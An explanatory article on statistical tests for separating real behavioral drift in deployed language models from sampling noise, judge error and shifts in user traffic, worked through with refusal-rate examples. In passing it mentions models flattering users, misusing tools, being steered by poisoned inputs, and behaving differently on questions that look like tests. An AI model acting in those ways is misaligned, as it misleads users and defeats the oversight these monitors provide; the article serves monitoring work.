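# Telling behavioral drift from noise when monitoring deployed language models

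## What a behavior monitor measures and why its numbers move

Behavior monitoring means repeatedly measuring how often a language model does a particular thing after its release, such as refusing a request, flattering a user, or calling a software tool it shouldn't. Both the companies that run these models and outside auditors do this because testing before release leaves gaps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, points out that laboratory tests miss much of what happens in real use and that a model can behave differently on the same input. It lists detecting drift among the field's open challenges.

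Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how often a deployed model shows a behavior on the same inputs. If a refusal rate rises from about 5% in spring to about 6% in summer, the model may have changed, but users may also have started asking for different things, or the whole difference may be due to chance. Economists have long faced the same problem with series such as inflation and unemployment. They have developed tests that fit a statistical model to a series and then look for patterns the model doesn't explain. Whether these tests can help with language models depends first on what the monitored numbers measure.

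### From responses to a daily rate

A monitor samples prompts and the model's responses to them. A judge, usually a second language model with written instructions, labels each response 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The average of a day's labels is that day's rate, so ninety days give a series of ninety rates. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes the more general point that scored interactions form a time series, and that change-detection methods dating back to the 1950s apply to it.

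Even refusal, which seems the easiest behavior to label, has many borderline cases, such as when a model asks what the user meant or helps with half of the request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if the assistant says anywhere in it that it is unable, unwilling or not permitted to do the task. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, sorts responses into five levels and counts two of them in its headline rate, open refusals and responses with no usable content. It puts deflections and partial help in a separate "soft refusal" band. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds a third label, "ambiguous", for responses that count in the denominator of the refusal rate but never in the numerator. Any of these rules can work for monitoring if the same one is used throughout.

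Sycophancy is harder to define. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) calls it a tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much, which leaves the difficulty of deciding how much is too much. *SyPS* (2026) uses a yes-or-no label, under which a response is sycophantic if it endorses the user's belief or framing uncritically instead of giving an independent assessment. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring the behavior in the literature, and no research that checked them against what people perceive as sycophantic. Two monitors of "sycophancy" may therefore be measuring different things.

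Tool misuse concerns agents, which are models that act through software such as search engines, databases or e-mail. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts three kinds of failure: calls with invalid arguments, unnecessary calls, and missing calls where the task needed a tool. Across the six models studied, the pooled rate of unnecessary calls was 13.1% before intervention. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) adds policy violations. Security specialists use the term more broadly. The risk list from OWASP, a security organization, includes harm that an attacker provokes by poisoning an agent's inputs, according to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Missing calls never appear in a log of calls, so a monitor has to measure their rate as a share of the tasks that required a tool.

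Judges also make mistakes, which can distort the measured rate of a behavior much more than they distort changes in that rate. The best of seven refusal judges compared in *Which Words a Model Fears* agreed with human labels on 95.1% of 2,250 responses. It caught 95.9% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the other responses. The test set was full of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so errors on ordinary traffic are probably rarer. Suppose a judge with these error rates grades a model that truly refuses 5% of the time. It correctly flags 4.8% of all responses (0.05 × 95.9%) and wrongly flags another 5.5% (0.95 × 5.8%), so the monitor shows 10.3%, about double the true rate. But if the true rate then rises by one point, the monitor shows a rise of 0.9 points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, relies on the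 same reasoning that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates the model before and after, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

### The four parts of a monitored rate

It helps to write the measured rate on day t as a sum:

yₜ = b + dₜ + cₜ + eₜ

The monitor records only y, not the separate terms. The baseline b is the rate during some reference period, including the judge's constant errors. Behavioral drift, dₜ, is how much the model's own behavior has changed since then. The term cₜ is the combined effect of confounders, which are everything other than the model that moves the measured rate, such as a new mix of users or an updated judge. Sampling noise, eₜ, is the variation that arises only because the monitor graded a finite number of random responses. It averages zero, and it is independent from day to day if the responses are independent.

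"The model" in dₜ has to mean the model as served. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the model but changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Either can change what the same input returns, so both belong in dₜ. Providers' own documents allow for both. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites Google's statement that one type of Gemini name always points to the latest stable model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) warns that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because the provider can still change the serving layer when a customer uses a frozen version.

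Drift can be sudden or gradual. Replacing a model overnight makes dₜ jump and stay at its new value. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) searched for such jumps by sending a one-letter prompt every hour, for more than four months, to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model). It flagged 37 suspected changes by comparing each set of 24 readings with the next 24. Comparing adjacent sets would miss a gradual change, which could come from a string of small updates or a slow rollout. For example, a refusal rate that climbs from 5% to 6% over 90 days rises by only about 0.011 percentage points a day.

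The choice of prompts determines how much of cₜ can affect a monitor's results. If the operator sends the same fixed set of probes each time, changes in user traffic cannot move the result, although a change of judge still can. However, the set covers only what its makers thought to ask, and, as Kaplan warns, a model may behave differently on questions that look like a test. Live traffic gives the rate that users actually encounter, but any change in who is asking, or what they ask about, also affects the series.

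### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for every candidate token, and the server draws the next token with a probability proportional to e^(zᵢ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. If the first word settles whether the response is a refusal, and the refusing word has a 5% chance against a single alternative at T = 1, the same scores give it a 1.5% chance at T = 0.7. Changing the temperature therefore changes what the monitor measures. Some randomness remains in practice even at temperature 0, where the server always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round when they add, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and on a busy server that order depends on how many other requests share the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference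 in the last digit can flip the choice when two scores nearly tie. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model answered one question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Hardware also contributes because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, successive requests often go to different processors. Fixing the seed of the random number generator removes only the randomness of the draw; *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists separate remedies for the numerical part. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, calls this kind of run-to-run variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it belongs under noise because the model has not changed.

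### How far an unchanged model's rate swings

Take a monitor that grades 500 responses a day for 90 days, and a model that refuses 5% of the time throughout. Each label x is 1 with probability p = 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Because x² equals x, the variance of one label is p − p², or p(1−p). Averaging n independent labels divides the variance by n, and the standard deviation, the typical size of a swing, is the square root:

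√(p(1−p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.0097, or 0.97 percentage points.

The expected count is 25 refusals a day, with a standard deviation of 4.9. About 95% of days have between 16 and 34 refusals, or a refusal rate between 3.2% and 6.8%. The rate changes by at least one percentage point from one day to the next about half the time. Over 90 days, the lowest daily count is typically around 14 and the highest around 38, so a dashboard would show rates from 2.8% to 7.6% even if the model never changed.

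The formula assumes that responses are independent and that each has the same 5% chance of being a refusal, which suits prompts drawn afresh from a large, stable pool. The refusal rate on a fixed probe set usually varies less. If the model refuses 50 of the 500 prompts half the time and never refuses the other 450, the average is still 5%, but the daily standard deviation drops to 0.71 points. If it always refuses the same 25 prompts and no others, there is no sampling noise. Dependence between responses can increase the noise. A judge that reads ten responses in one call, as in *Which Words a Model Fears*, can make correlated errors, in which case 500 labels carry less information than 500 independent ones.

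Kaplan measured the noise directly with a null test, which puts the same questions to an unchanged model twice and compares the results. Across 40 model configurations, each tested on 180 questions about self-interested behavior, the two rates typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The binomial formula gives a similar figure (3.2 points for two sets of 180 answers at a rate of 90%). Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, while the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability.

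### Telling a pattern from chance

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might contradict. For the monitor, the null hypothesis is that its numbers vary only because of sampling noise, with dₜ and cₜ both zero. Suppose a rule raises an alarm on any day with fewer than 16 or more than 34 refusals. If the null hypothesis is true, every alarm is false, and the rule raises one on about 5% of days. Over 90 days, it should raise four or five false alarms and has a 99% chance of raising at least one.

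Power is the probability of an alarm when something has changed. On a single day, this rule has a power of about 20% if the true rate has risen to 6%, about 50% at 7% and about 80% at 8%. Kaplan also uses power to state a measurement's precision, as the minimum detectable drift, which is the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would catch 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 2.7 points for one day of 500 responses. Detecting smaller changes requires averaging over many days. The average of 30 days has a standard deviation of only 0.18 points if the daily errors are independent.

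The order of daily counts also carries information. A residual is an observation minus the fitted model's prediction. If the model predicts a constant 25 refusals a day, then six days with 21, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 29 refusals leave residuals of −4, −3, −1, +1, +3 and +4. No single day stands out, but the counts rise steadily. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, measures this pattern. At a lag of one day, it is the sum of the products of each residual and the one before it (29), divided by the sum of the squared residuals (52), which gives 0.56. If the same counts came in the order 24, 29, 28, 21, 22, 26, their average and spread would be unchanged, but the autocorrelation would fall to 0.10.

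Six days are too few to draw a conclusion, since chance often produces a short run like the first. Over 90 days, if the residuals are only independent sampling noise, their autocorrelations should be close to zero. A residual-structure test checks whether the autocorrelations are further from zero than chance would explain, or whether the residuals contain a trend or a break. The Ljung–Box test, which pools the autocorrelations at several lags, is a standard example.

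If a model drifts upward, its residuals are low early and high late, which makes them autocorrelated. A user base that slowly shifts toward riskier requests produces the same pattern even if the model hasn't changed. Rejecting the null hypothesis of pure sampling noise therefore shows only that dₜ or cₜ has moved, so autocorrelation alone doesn't show that the model changed.

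## What tests for leftover autocorrelation can show

Any finite series of residuals shows some autocorrelation by chance, so econometricians use formal tests to decide whether there is more than chance would explain. The four standard tests are Durbin–Watson (1950), Box–Pierce (1970), Ljung–Box (1978) and Breusch–Godfrey (1978). Their null hypothesis is that the residuals have no autocorrelation at the lags the test covers. The simplest version for a monitor fits a constant rate, so each day's residual is that day's rate minus the average over the whole period.

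### Four statistics for the same pattern

The Durbin–Watson statistic compares each residual uₜ with the next one:

DW = Σ(uₜ₊₁ − uₜ)² / Σuₜ²

Multiplying out the square shows that in a long series DW is about 2(1 − r₁), where r₁ is the autocorrelation at a lag of one day. A value of 2 means no autocorrelation, values toward 0 mean that neighboring residuals resemble each other, and values toward 4 mean that they alternate. The exact threshold depends on the predictors in the fitted model, so published tables give two bounds with an inconclusive zone between them. Stata's manual page *regress postestimation time series* gives the bounds for 30 observations and three predictors, counting the constant. The test rejects the null hypothesis in favor of positive autocorrelation if DW is below 1.284, does not reject it if DW is above 1.567, and is inconclusive in between.

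The Durbin–Watson test checks for autocorrelation only at the first lag. Baum and Schaffer (2013), in *A general approach to testing for autocorrelation*, call such a test dangerous for teaching because students may take a failure to reject as "a clean bill of health". The Durbin–Watson test is also biased toward finding no autocorrelation if the fitted model uses earlier values of the series as predictors.

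The Breusch–Godfrey test avoids both limits with a second regression. The analyst regresses the residuals on the original predictors and on the residuals from the previous p days. If past residuals help predict the current one, the R² of this regression (the share of variance it explains) is higher than chance would give. Under the null hypothesis of no autocorrelation, the test statistic N·R², where N is the number of observations, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

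Box–Pierce and Ljung–Box are portmanteau tests, which pool many autocorrelations without a particular alternative in view. Box–Pierce adds up the squared autocorrelations at lags 1 to m and multiplies by the length of the series n. Ljung–Box gives each lag a slightly larger weight:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ²/(n − k), summed over k = 1 to m

The Box–Pierce and Ljung–Box statistics are both compared with a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. The extra weight in Ljung–Box matters in short series, where Box–Pierce comes out too small. In *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*, Ljung and Box (1977) simulated 4,000 series and fitted the correct model to each, so a 5% test should have rejected 5% of them. With 50 observations and 10 lags, Box–Pierce rejected 2.3% and Ljung–Box 5.3%. With 100 observations, the figures were 3.4% and 5.0%.

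The six daily refusal counts from the earlier example (21, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 29) are enough to compute all four by hand at a single lag.

| Test | Lags covered | Statistic | Reference | Value for the six days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durbin–Watson | 1 | Σ(uₜ₊₁ − uₜ)²/Σuₜ² | tabulated bounds below 2 | 0.27 |
| Breusch–Godfrey | 1 to p | N·R² | chi-squared, p degrees of freedom | 2.91 |
| Box–Pierce | 1 to m | n Σrₖ² | chi-squared, m degrees of freedom | 1.87 |
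| Ljung–Box | 1 to m | n(n + 2) Σrₖ²/(n − k) | chi-squared, m degrees of freedom | 2.99 |

The last three statistics are all below 3.84, the 5% threshold at one lag, so none of these tests rejects the hypothesis of no autocorrelation, even though the counts rise every day. The same counts in the shuffled order give a Durbin–Watson value of 1.77.

### Ljung–Box on 90 days of refusal rates

In the running example of 500 responses a day over 90 days, the residuals are the daily rates minus their 90-day average. The autocorrelations of these residuals at lags of 1 to 10 days, calculated as for the six daily counts, are r₁ to r₁₀.

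If the residuals are independent noise, each rₖ is roughly normal around zero with variance (n − k)/(n(n + 2)), so its typical size is about 0.10. The formula for Q divides each squared autocorrelation by this variance, so when there is only noise, each lag contributes about 1 on average and Q averages about 10. A chi-squared variable with 10 degrees of freedom exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects when Q is above 18.3. Ten autocorrelations of 0.10 would give a Q of 9.8. Ten of 0.14 would give 19.2, enough to reject, even though a single value of 0.14 is not unusual.

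The 5% false-alarm rate is approximate. In simulations reported in Hyndman's *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test* (2014), the rate with 10 lags was about 1.5 points too high for series of 50 observations and about 1 point too high for series of 100. The rate for a 90-day monitor should therefore be about 6%.

The chi-squared reference also requires independent residuals with constant variance. *Asymptotic Inference of Autocovariances of Stationary Processes* (2011) cites an argument by Romano and Thombs that, for a fixed number of lags, this reference fails if the data are uncorrelated but not independent. A monitor that grades 500 responses on weekdays and 100 at weekends breaks the equal-variance condition, because its weekend rates are noisier. A simple fix is to divide each residual by its own binomial standard error. Another is to use a robust version of the test that allows for changing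 variance. In one of Baum and Schaffer's examples, the robust version reduced the first-lag statistic from 130.9 to 55.9.

Testing the 45,000 individual 0-or-1 labels instead of the daily averages would be a mistake, mainly because the test would lose power. A one-point drift that produces an autocorrelation of 0.08 in the daily rates, as shown below, produces an autocorrelation of only 0.0002 in the labels, which a test using ten lags has almost no chance of detecting. The p-values can also be wrong. In *Robustness of the Ljung-Box Test and its Rank Equivalent*, Burns (2002) simulated series of 0-or-1 values and found that the test's p-values were badly off when ones were rare. With 5% ones, the problem was severe at 100 observations and had disappeared at 10,000, but with 1% ones it persisted even at 10,000.

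### How many lags to include

More lags let the test pick up slower patterns, but every lag without autocorrelation adds noise to Q and raises the threshold. Grigoletto and Lisi (2026), in *Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests in the Presence of Simple, Mixed, and Multiple Seasonal*, list the rules of thumb in use and find that none is best everywhere. For 90 days, these rules give:

- 5 lags, whatever the length of the series
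- 4 or 5, from the natural logarithm of n
- 10, from the smaller of 10 and n/5
- 20, whatever the length of the series

Burns's simulations suggest that the test becomes less reliable once the number of lags exceeds about 5% of the series length, which again means 4 or 5 lags. Hyndman considers this limit too strict, because the false-alarm rate at the 5% level stays close to 5% well beyond it.

Live traffic often has a weekly rhythm, which shows up at lags of 7 and 14 days. Hyndman's rule for seasonal data is to test lags up to twice the period, which here means 14. Grigoletto and Lisi instead let the analyst choose which lags to test together, for example 1 to 5 plus 7 and 14. Separate tests for short and weekly lags would leave the overall false-alarm rate undefined. Either test can also mislead on its own. In Grigoletto and Lisi's simulations, some fitted models captured the seasonal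 pattern but ignored correlation between neighboring observations. A nominal 5% test of the seasonal lags alone then rejected 12.5% to 35.6% of the time, although those lags had little or no autocorrelation.

Analysts should choose m before looking at the data, whichever rule they use. Trying several values and reporting the most striking result raises the false-alarm rate.

### Testing after fitting an autoregression

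An analyst who expects some day-to-day correlation may fit an autoregression, which predicts today's rate partly from earlier ones. The first-order version is

yₜ = μ + φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + uₜ

where μ is the average rate and φ is the share of yesterday's deviation that carries over to today. The fitting procedure picks φ to make the residuals as small as possible, which removes most of their correlation at the first lag. The remaining autocorrelations are then smaller than those of true noise, and the usual threshold would be too high. The standard correction subtracts one degree of freedom for each fitted autoregressive or moving-average coefficient (a moving-average coefficient carries over part of an earlier error). With 10 lags and one coefficient, 9 degrees of freedom remain and the threshold falls from 18.3 to 16.9. The average μ does not count. As *Diagnostic Checking for Wasserstein Autoregression*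 (2025) explains, the correction rests on theory in which the number of lags is large, though still far smaller than the number of observations. It is therefore least reliable with only two or three lags.

For drift monitoring, the larger danger is that the autoregression absorbs the drift, treating part of a real change in behavior as ordinary persistence. Wei, Xie and Rahnev (2021), in *Inferring serial correlation with dynamic backgrounds*, study this problem in psychology, where people's reaction times are autocorrelated and also shift as they learn or tire. They warn that "unmodeled background drift can masquerade as autocorrelation". In their illustration the true φ is 0.1, and fitting an autoregression without allowing for the drift overestimates it.

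An example in Stata's manual shows how easily added lags can make a model pass. A regression of yearly consumption on the government wage bill from 1920 to 1941 fails the Durbin–Watson test badly, with a statistic of 0.32 against a lower bound of about 1. After the analyst adds the previous two years' consumption as predictors, the Breusch–Godfrey test no longer detects autocorrelation (p = 0.75 at one lag). The new model describes the persistence in consumption but does not explain its cause.

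### Why drift produces autocorrelation

Suppose that a model's refusal rate rises in a straight line by a total of d over the monitoring period, while the monitor still fits a constant. Once the average is gone, the drift's part of the residual runs evenly from −d/2 to +d/2. Its average square is

(1/d) ∫ x² dx from −d/2 to d/2 = d²/12

Sampling noise adds its own variance σ², so the residuals have a total variance of σ² + d²/12.

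Now multiply the residual on one day by the residual k days earlier. Each is a drift part plus a noise part, so the product has four terms. The three that contain noise average zero, because the noise is independent from day to day. What remains is the drift part on one day times the drift part k days before. If k is small compared with the whole period, the two are almost equal, and their product averages about d²/12. The autocorrelation at every short lag is therefore about

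(d²/12) / (σ² + d²/12)

In the running example, σ² is 0.95 squared percentage points (0.97²). A drift of one point gives d²/12 = 0.083 and an autocorrelation of 0.083/1.033, or about 0.08. In a period of only 90 days, the autocorrelation falls slowly as the lag increases, from 0.078 at one day to 0.054 at ten.

Casini, Deng and Perron (2021) prove more generally, in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, that changes in the mean that the fitted model ignores add a positive constant to the measured autocovariance (the numerator of the autocorrelation) at every lag. They give the exact constant for sudden steps and a lower bound for means that also change smoothly. A single step of size d halfway through the period adds d²/4, three times as much as a gradual drift that ends at the same level, so a step is much easier to find with these tests.

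The chance that a Ljung–Box test detects a drift depends on the noncentrality, λ, which is n times the sum of the squared true autocorrelations. *GCov-Based Portmanteau Test* (2023) shows that in large samples with weak autocorrelation, a portmanteau statistic follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which shifts upward as λ grows. For the one-point drift, with 90 days of data and an autocorrelation of 0.081 at each of ten lags, λ = 90 × 10 × 0.081² ≈ 5.9. The statistic would then exceed the test's threshold of 18.3 about 31% of the time. This is a large-sample approximation that treats the autocorrelation as equal at all ten lags. Since the autocorrelation weakens with the lag, the true detection rate for 90 days is probably somewhat lower.

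### A harmless confounder gives the same result

Now remove the drift. The model refuses at exactly the same rate throughout, but the mix of users changes slowly, perhaps because students come and go with the school calendar. Suppose this moves the measured rate up and down around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the movement has an autocorrelation of 0.8 from one day to the next, 0.8² at two days, and so on. Its variance is 0.25, so the autocorrelation of the measured rate at lag k is

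0.25 × 0.8ᵏ / (0.95 + 0.25)

This gives autocorrelations of 0.17 at a lag of one day and 0.02 at ten days. Their squares over the ten lags add up to 0.076, so λ is about 6.9 and the Ljung–Box test rejects about 37% of the time.

| What happens over the 90 days | Autocorrelation at lags 1, 5 and 10 | λ | Chance that Ljung–Box rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sampling noise | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Gradual drift of one point | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 5.9 | 31% |
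| Harmless confounder, no drift | 0.17, 0.07, 0.02 | 6.9 | 37% |
| Step of one point halfway through | 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 39 | over 99% |

The rejection rates in the table are large-sample approximations for ten lags. At these rates, a confounder of ordinary size can set off the test slightly more often than a real one-point drift. For an auditor who thought the two equally likely beforehand, a rejection should lower the probability of drift slightly, from 50% to 46%.

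In principle, the two can be told apart because drift produces nearly flat autocorrelations, while the confounder's fade quickly. But 90 days of data would rarely show this difference, because each measured autocorrelation has a chance error of about 0.10, larger than the 0.08 that the drift produces. Q also sums the squared autocorrelations, which discards their order across lags.

Rejecting the hypothesis of no leftover autocorrelation means that a constant rate plus independent sampling noise is the wrong description of the series, but it doesn't show that the model drifted. In its consumption example, Stata's manual similarly warns that a significant result need not come from an autoregressive process, because other faults in the fitted model can also cause one. The next step after a rejection is to find out what changed. With a fixed probe set, the most likely causes are changes in the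 model or the judge.

### What the tests are good for

Tests for leftover autocorrelation use only the daily rates that the monitor already has, so they need no extra prompts or grading, and they run in a fraction of a second. A slow rise, a rise followed by a fall, a step, and a weekly cycle can all leave autocorrelation behind, so an operator can check for all of them at once without guessing which to expect.

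These tests are perhaps most useful for detecting when ordinary error bars are too small. In the harmless confounder example, suppose the operator wants a baseline rate from the 90-day average. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the daily rates, 1.10 points, by √90 and gives a standard error of 0.12 points. But rates on neighboring days move together, so 90 days carry less information than 90 independent measurements, and the true standard error is about 0.19 points. A nominal 95% interval would miss the long-run average about 22% of the time. Any alarm that relied on the same formula would go off too often, so a significant Ljung–Box result is a reason not to trust the formula.

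The warning becomes less useful as the monitor grades more responses. Hyndman points out that, with enough data, residuals should be expected to fail the test because no fitted model is exactly right. If an operator graded 50,000 responses a day, sampling noise in the refusal rate would fall to about 0.1 percentage points. A confounder of that size would then trigger Ljung–Box nearly every time, although nobody would care about so small a change.

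### Why passing the test proves little

When Ljung–Box does not reject, the result is only weak evidence that the model is stable. In the running example, the test fails to reject 69% of the time when there is a one-point drift and 95% of the time when there is no drift or confounder. An auditor who gave these two cases even odds should lower the probability of drift only from 50% to 42%. The result is also weak evidence that the error bars are accurate, since the test fails to reject 63% of the time when the confounder that made them too small is present.

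The test rarely detects smaller drifts. The autocorrelation grows with the square of the drift, and λ with the square of the autocorrelation, so halving a small drift cuts λ to about a sixteenth. By the same approximation, the test detects a half-point drift 6% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate, but would almost always detect a two-point drift. Less noise helps for the same reason. On the fixed probe set described earlier, where daily noise is 0.71 points, the chance of detecting a one-point drift rises to about 85%. A passing result therefore means little unless the report also gives the size of drift that the test could have detected.

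The Ljung–Box and Box–Pierce tests can miss leftover autocorrelation because they don't test for a specific alternative. The documentation for the seasonal-adjustment program JDemetra+, *Ljung-Box test*, cautions that they "sometimes fail to reject a poorly fitting model". *On the power of Portmanteau serial correlation tests* finds that at common sample sizes, they can have substantially less power than the best possible tests. Ljung and Box measured this loss by fitting a first-order autoregression to series of 100 observations from a second-order process. In one setting, a test aimed at the missing coefficient detected the error 59.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% for their own statistic with 10 lags and 23.7% with 30. They advised analysts who know what kind of fault to expect to test for it directly. An operator worried about gradual drift can test for a trend, which has considerably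 more power to detect it.

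## Testing for a trend or break when the noise is autocorrelated

The most direct test for gradual drift fits a straight line to the daily rates and checks whether its slope differs from zero. Other tests look for a sudden break or a level that wanders. All these tests compare the movement in the series with what noise alone would produce, so they depend on how noise behaves over weeks, which is much harder to estimate than its size on a single day.

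### Regression on time

The regression is

yₜ = a + bt + uₜ

where b is the change per day and uₜ is whatever the line doesn't explain. If the daily errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the estimated drift over the whole window of T days, bT, has a standard error of about

σ√(12/T)

The 12 appears because the squared distances of T days from their midpoint add up to about T³/12. In the running example, the standard error is 0.97 × √(12/90), or 0.36 points, and the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 times that, or 1.0 points. The trend test therefore detects a one-point drift about 80% of the time, compared with about 31% for Ljung–Box on the same data.

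Now add the harmless confounder from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and an autocorrelation of 0.8. The regression gives neighboring days almost the same weight, so errors that move together don't cancel. The standard error then depends on the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance γ₀ plus twice the autocovariances at all lags:

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is 1.20 and the autocovariances add up to 1.0, so ω² is 3.20. The true standard error is √(12 × 3.20/90), or 0.65 points. An analyst who ignores autocorrelation would use 0.40 instead and reject whenever the estimated drift exceeded 0.78 points. With no drift at all, this would happen about 23% of the time. Using the right standard error brings false alarms back to 5%, but the minimum detectable drift rises to about 1.8 points. (These are large-sample figures. Exact calculation for 90 days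 gives about 21% and 1.7 points.)

In practice the analyst has to estimate ω² from the same short series. The HAC estimator of Newey and West adds up the measured autocovariances at the first L lags, with weights that fall in a straight line:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) γ̂ₖ, summed over k = 1 to L

One common rule, which Casini and colleagues use in their simulations, sets L to about 0.75 times the cube root of T. For 90 days that gives three lags, which is too few for this confounder. Even with perfectly measured autocovariances, the estimate would be 1.7 instead of 3.2, and the trend test would still raise false alarms about 15% of the time. Adding lags captures more of the persistence but makes the estimate noisier. Kiefer, Vogelsang and Bunzel proposed using all the lags and raising the critical values to compensate. Casini and colleagues point out that this method is valid only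 if the series is stationary, meaning its statistical properties stay the same over time.

### Tests for a break

The CUSUM test of Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975) checks whether forecast errors pile up on one side. Each day, the analyst predicts the rate from the average of all earlier days and records the error, scaled so that every day has the same variance:

wₜ = (yₜ − ȳₜ₋₁) / √(1 + 1/(t − 1))

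The test divides the running sum of these recursive residuals by σ̂√T. It rejects the hypothesis of a constant rate if the absolute value of the result ever crosses the line λ(1 + 2t/T). *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (Otto and Breitung, 2020) gives λ = 0.947 for a 5% test.

By day 90 of the running example, the line corresponds to an accumulated error of about 26 points. A gradual one-point drift produces only 22.5 on average, because the running average follows the drift and removes half of it. The test detects this drift roughly 40% of the time, half as often as the trend regression. Otto and Breitung attribute the low power to the residuals from before a change, which add noise but no information. Their alternative sums the residuals backward from the latest one and is considerably more powerful when a break comes in the middle or at the end of the window.

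A sup-F test searches for a break at an unknown date. For each candidate date τ, the analyst compares the average before it, ȳ₁, with the average after it, ȳ₂:

F(τ) = (ȳ₂ − ȳ₁)² / [s²(1/τ + 1/(T − τ))]

Here s² is the variance within the two periods, and the test statistic is the largest F(τ). Searching over many dates makes a large value more likely by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than for a known date. Andrews (1993) worked out the general theory. If the analyst excludes the first and last 15% of days, the 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date chosen in advance. On a 90-day series, this excludes break dates in the last 13 days from the search.

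With independent noise, the sup-F test detects a one-point step halfway through the window more than 95% of the time. The trend regression does just as well, because a line fitted through a step still slopes. Sup-F is better at detecting later steps. If the step comes 18 days before the end, sup-F detects it at least 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the trend regression. Sup-F is less suited to gradual drift, because a gradual one-point rise makes the averages of the two halves differ by only half a point.

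Bai and Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their "double maximum" test computes the best statistic for one break, two breaks and so on up to a limit, and takes the largest. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, consider such tests arguably the most useful for deciding whether anything has changed. A single-break test can miss a refusal rate that rises after an update and falls back after a rollback. When the errors are autocorrelated, the analyst replaces s² with a HAC estimate, but Casini and Perron warn that false-alarm rates can still be wrong if the autocorrelation is strong.

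### Stationarity tests with opposite nulls

The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, takes as its null hypothesis that the series is stationary around a fixed level. (Another version allows a fixed trend line.) It uses Sₜ, the running sum of deviations from the average. Mukhia, Luwang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Patterns in the Blockchain*, who apply the test to cryptocurrency trading, write the statistic as

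KPSS = ΣSₜ² / (T²ω̂²)

When the level drifts, deviations stay on one side of the average for weeks, so their running sum becomes large. The test rejects at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 0.463. If the analyst knew ω² exactly, the statistic would average 0.17 under independent noise and 0.96 with a gradual one-point drift.

The Dickey–Fuller test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. It regresses each day's change on the previous day's level:

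yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = α + ρyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The coefficient ρ is zero for a random walk and negative for a series that tends to return to a fixed level. The test rejects the random walk when ρ̂ divided by its standard error is below about −2.9. The augmented version adds earlier changes as predictors to account for autocorrelation.

An auditor shouldn't take a Dickey–Fuller rejection as evidence that a model is stable. In the running example with a one-point drift, ρ is about −0.92 and the ratio is about −8.7, so the test would reject a random walk almost every time. It rejects because, with sampling noise, an unusually high count is normally followed by a lower one, even if the model is drifting. KPSS can reject stationarity on the same data, since a slow trend with independent noise is neither a random walk nor stationary around a fixed level.

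| Test | Null hypothesis | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Trend regression | Slope of zero | Steady rise or fall |
| CUSUM | Constant rate | Lasting change fairly early in the window |
| Sup-F | No break | Single step at an unknown date |
| KPSS | Stationary around a fixed level | Level that drifts or wanders |
| Dickey–Fuller | Random walk | Tendency to return to a fixed level |

### Why persistent noise can look like drift

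A confounder with a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.8 loses half of any deviation in about three days, so it rises and falls many times in a 90-day window. At 0.99, the half-life is 69 days. The confounder might then rise just once in the window, and no test using only that window's data could reliably distinguish its effect from model drift.

Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2017), in *Further Results on Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, study standard HAC tests for a trend when the errors may follow any stationary second-order autoregression, which predicts each value from the previous two. They prove that the worst-case false-alarm rate is 100%, however high the critical value. Some of these autoregressions produce errors that are almost a straight line over the window, so the fitted line leaves tiny residuals and the test statistic becomes enormous. *On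 Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2013) shows that a first-order autoregression is enough to produce the same result for a test of the average level.

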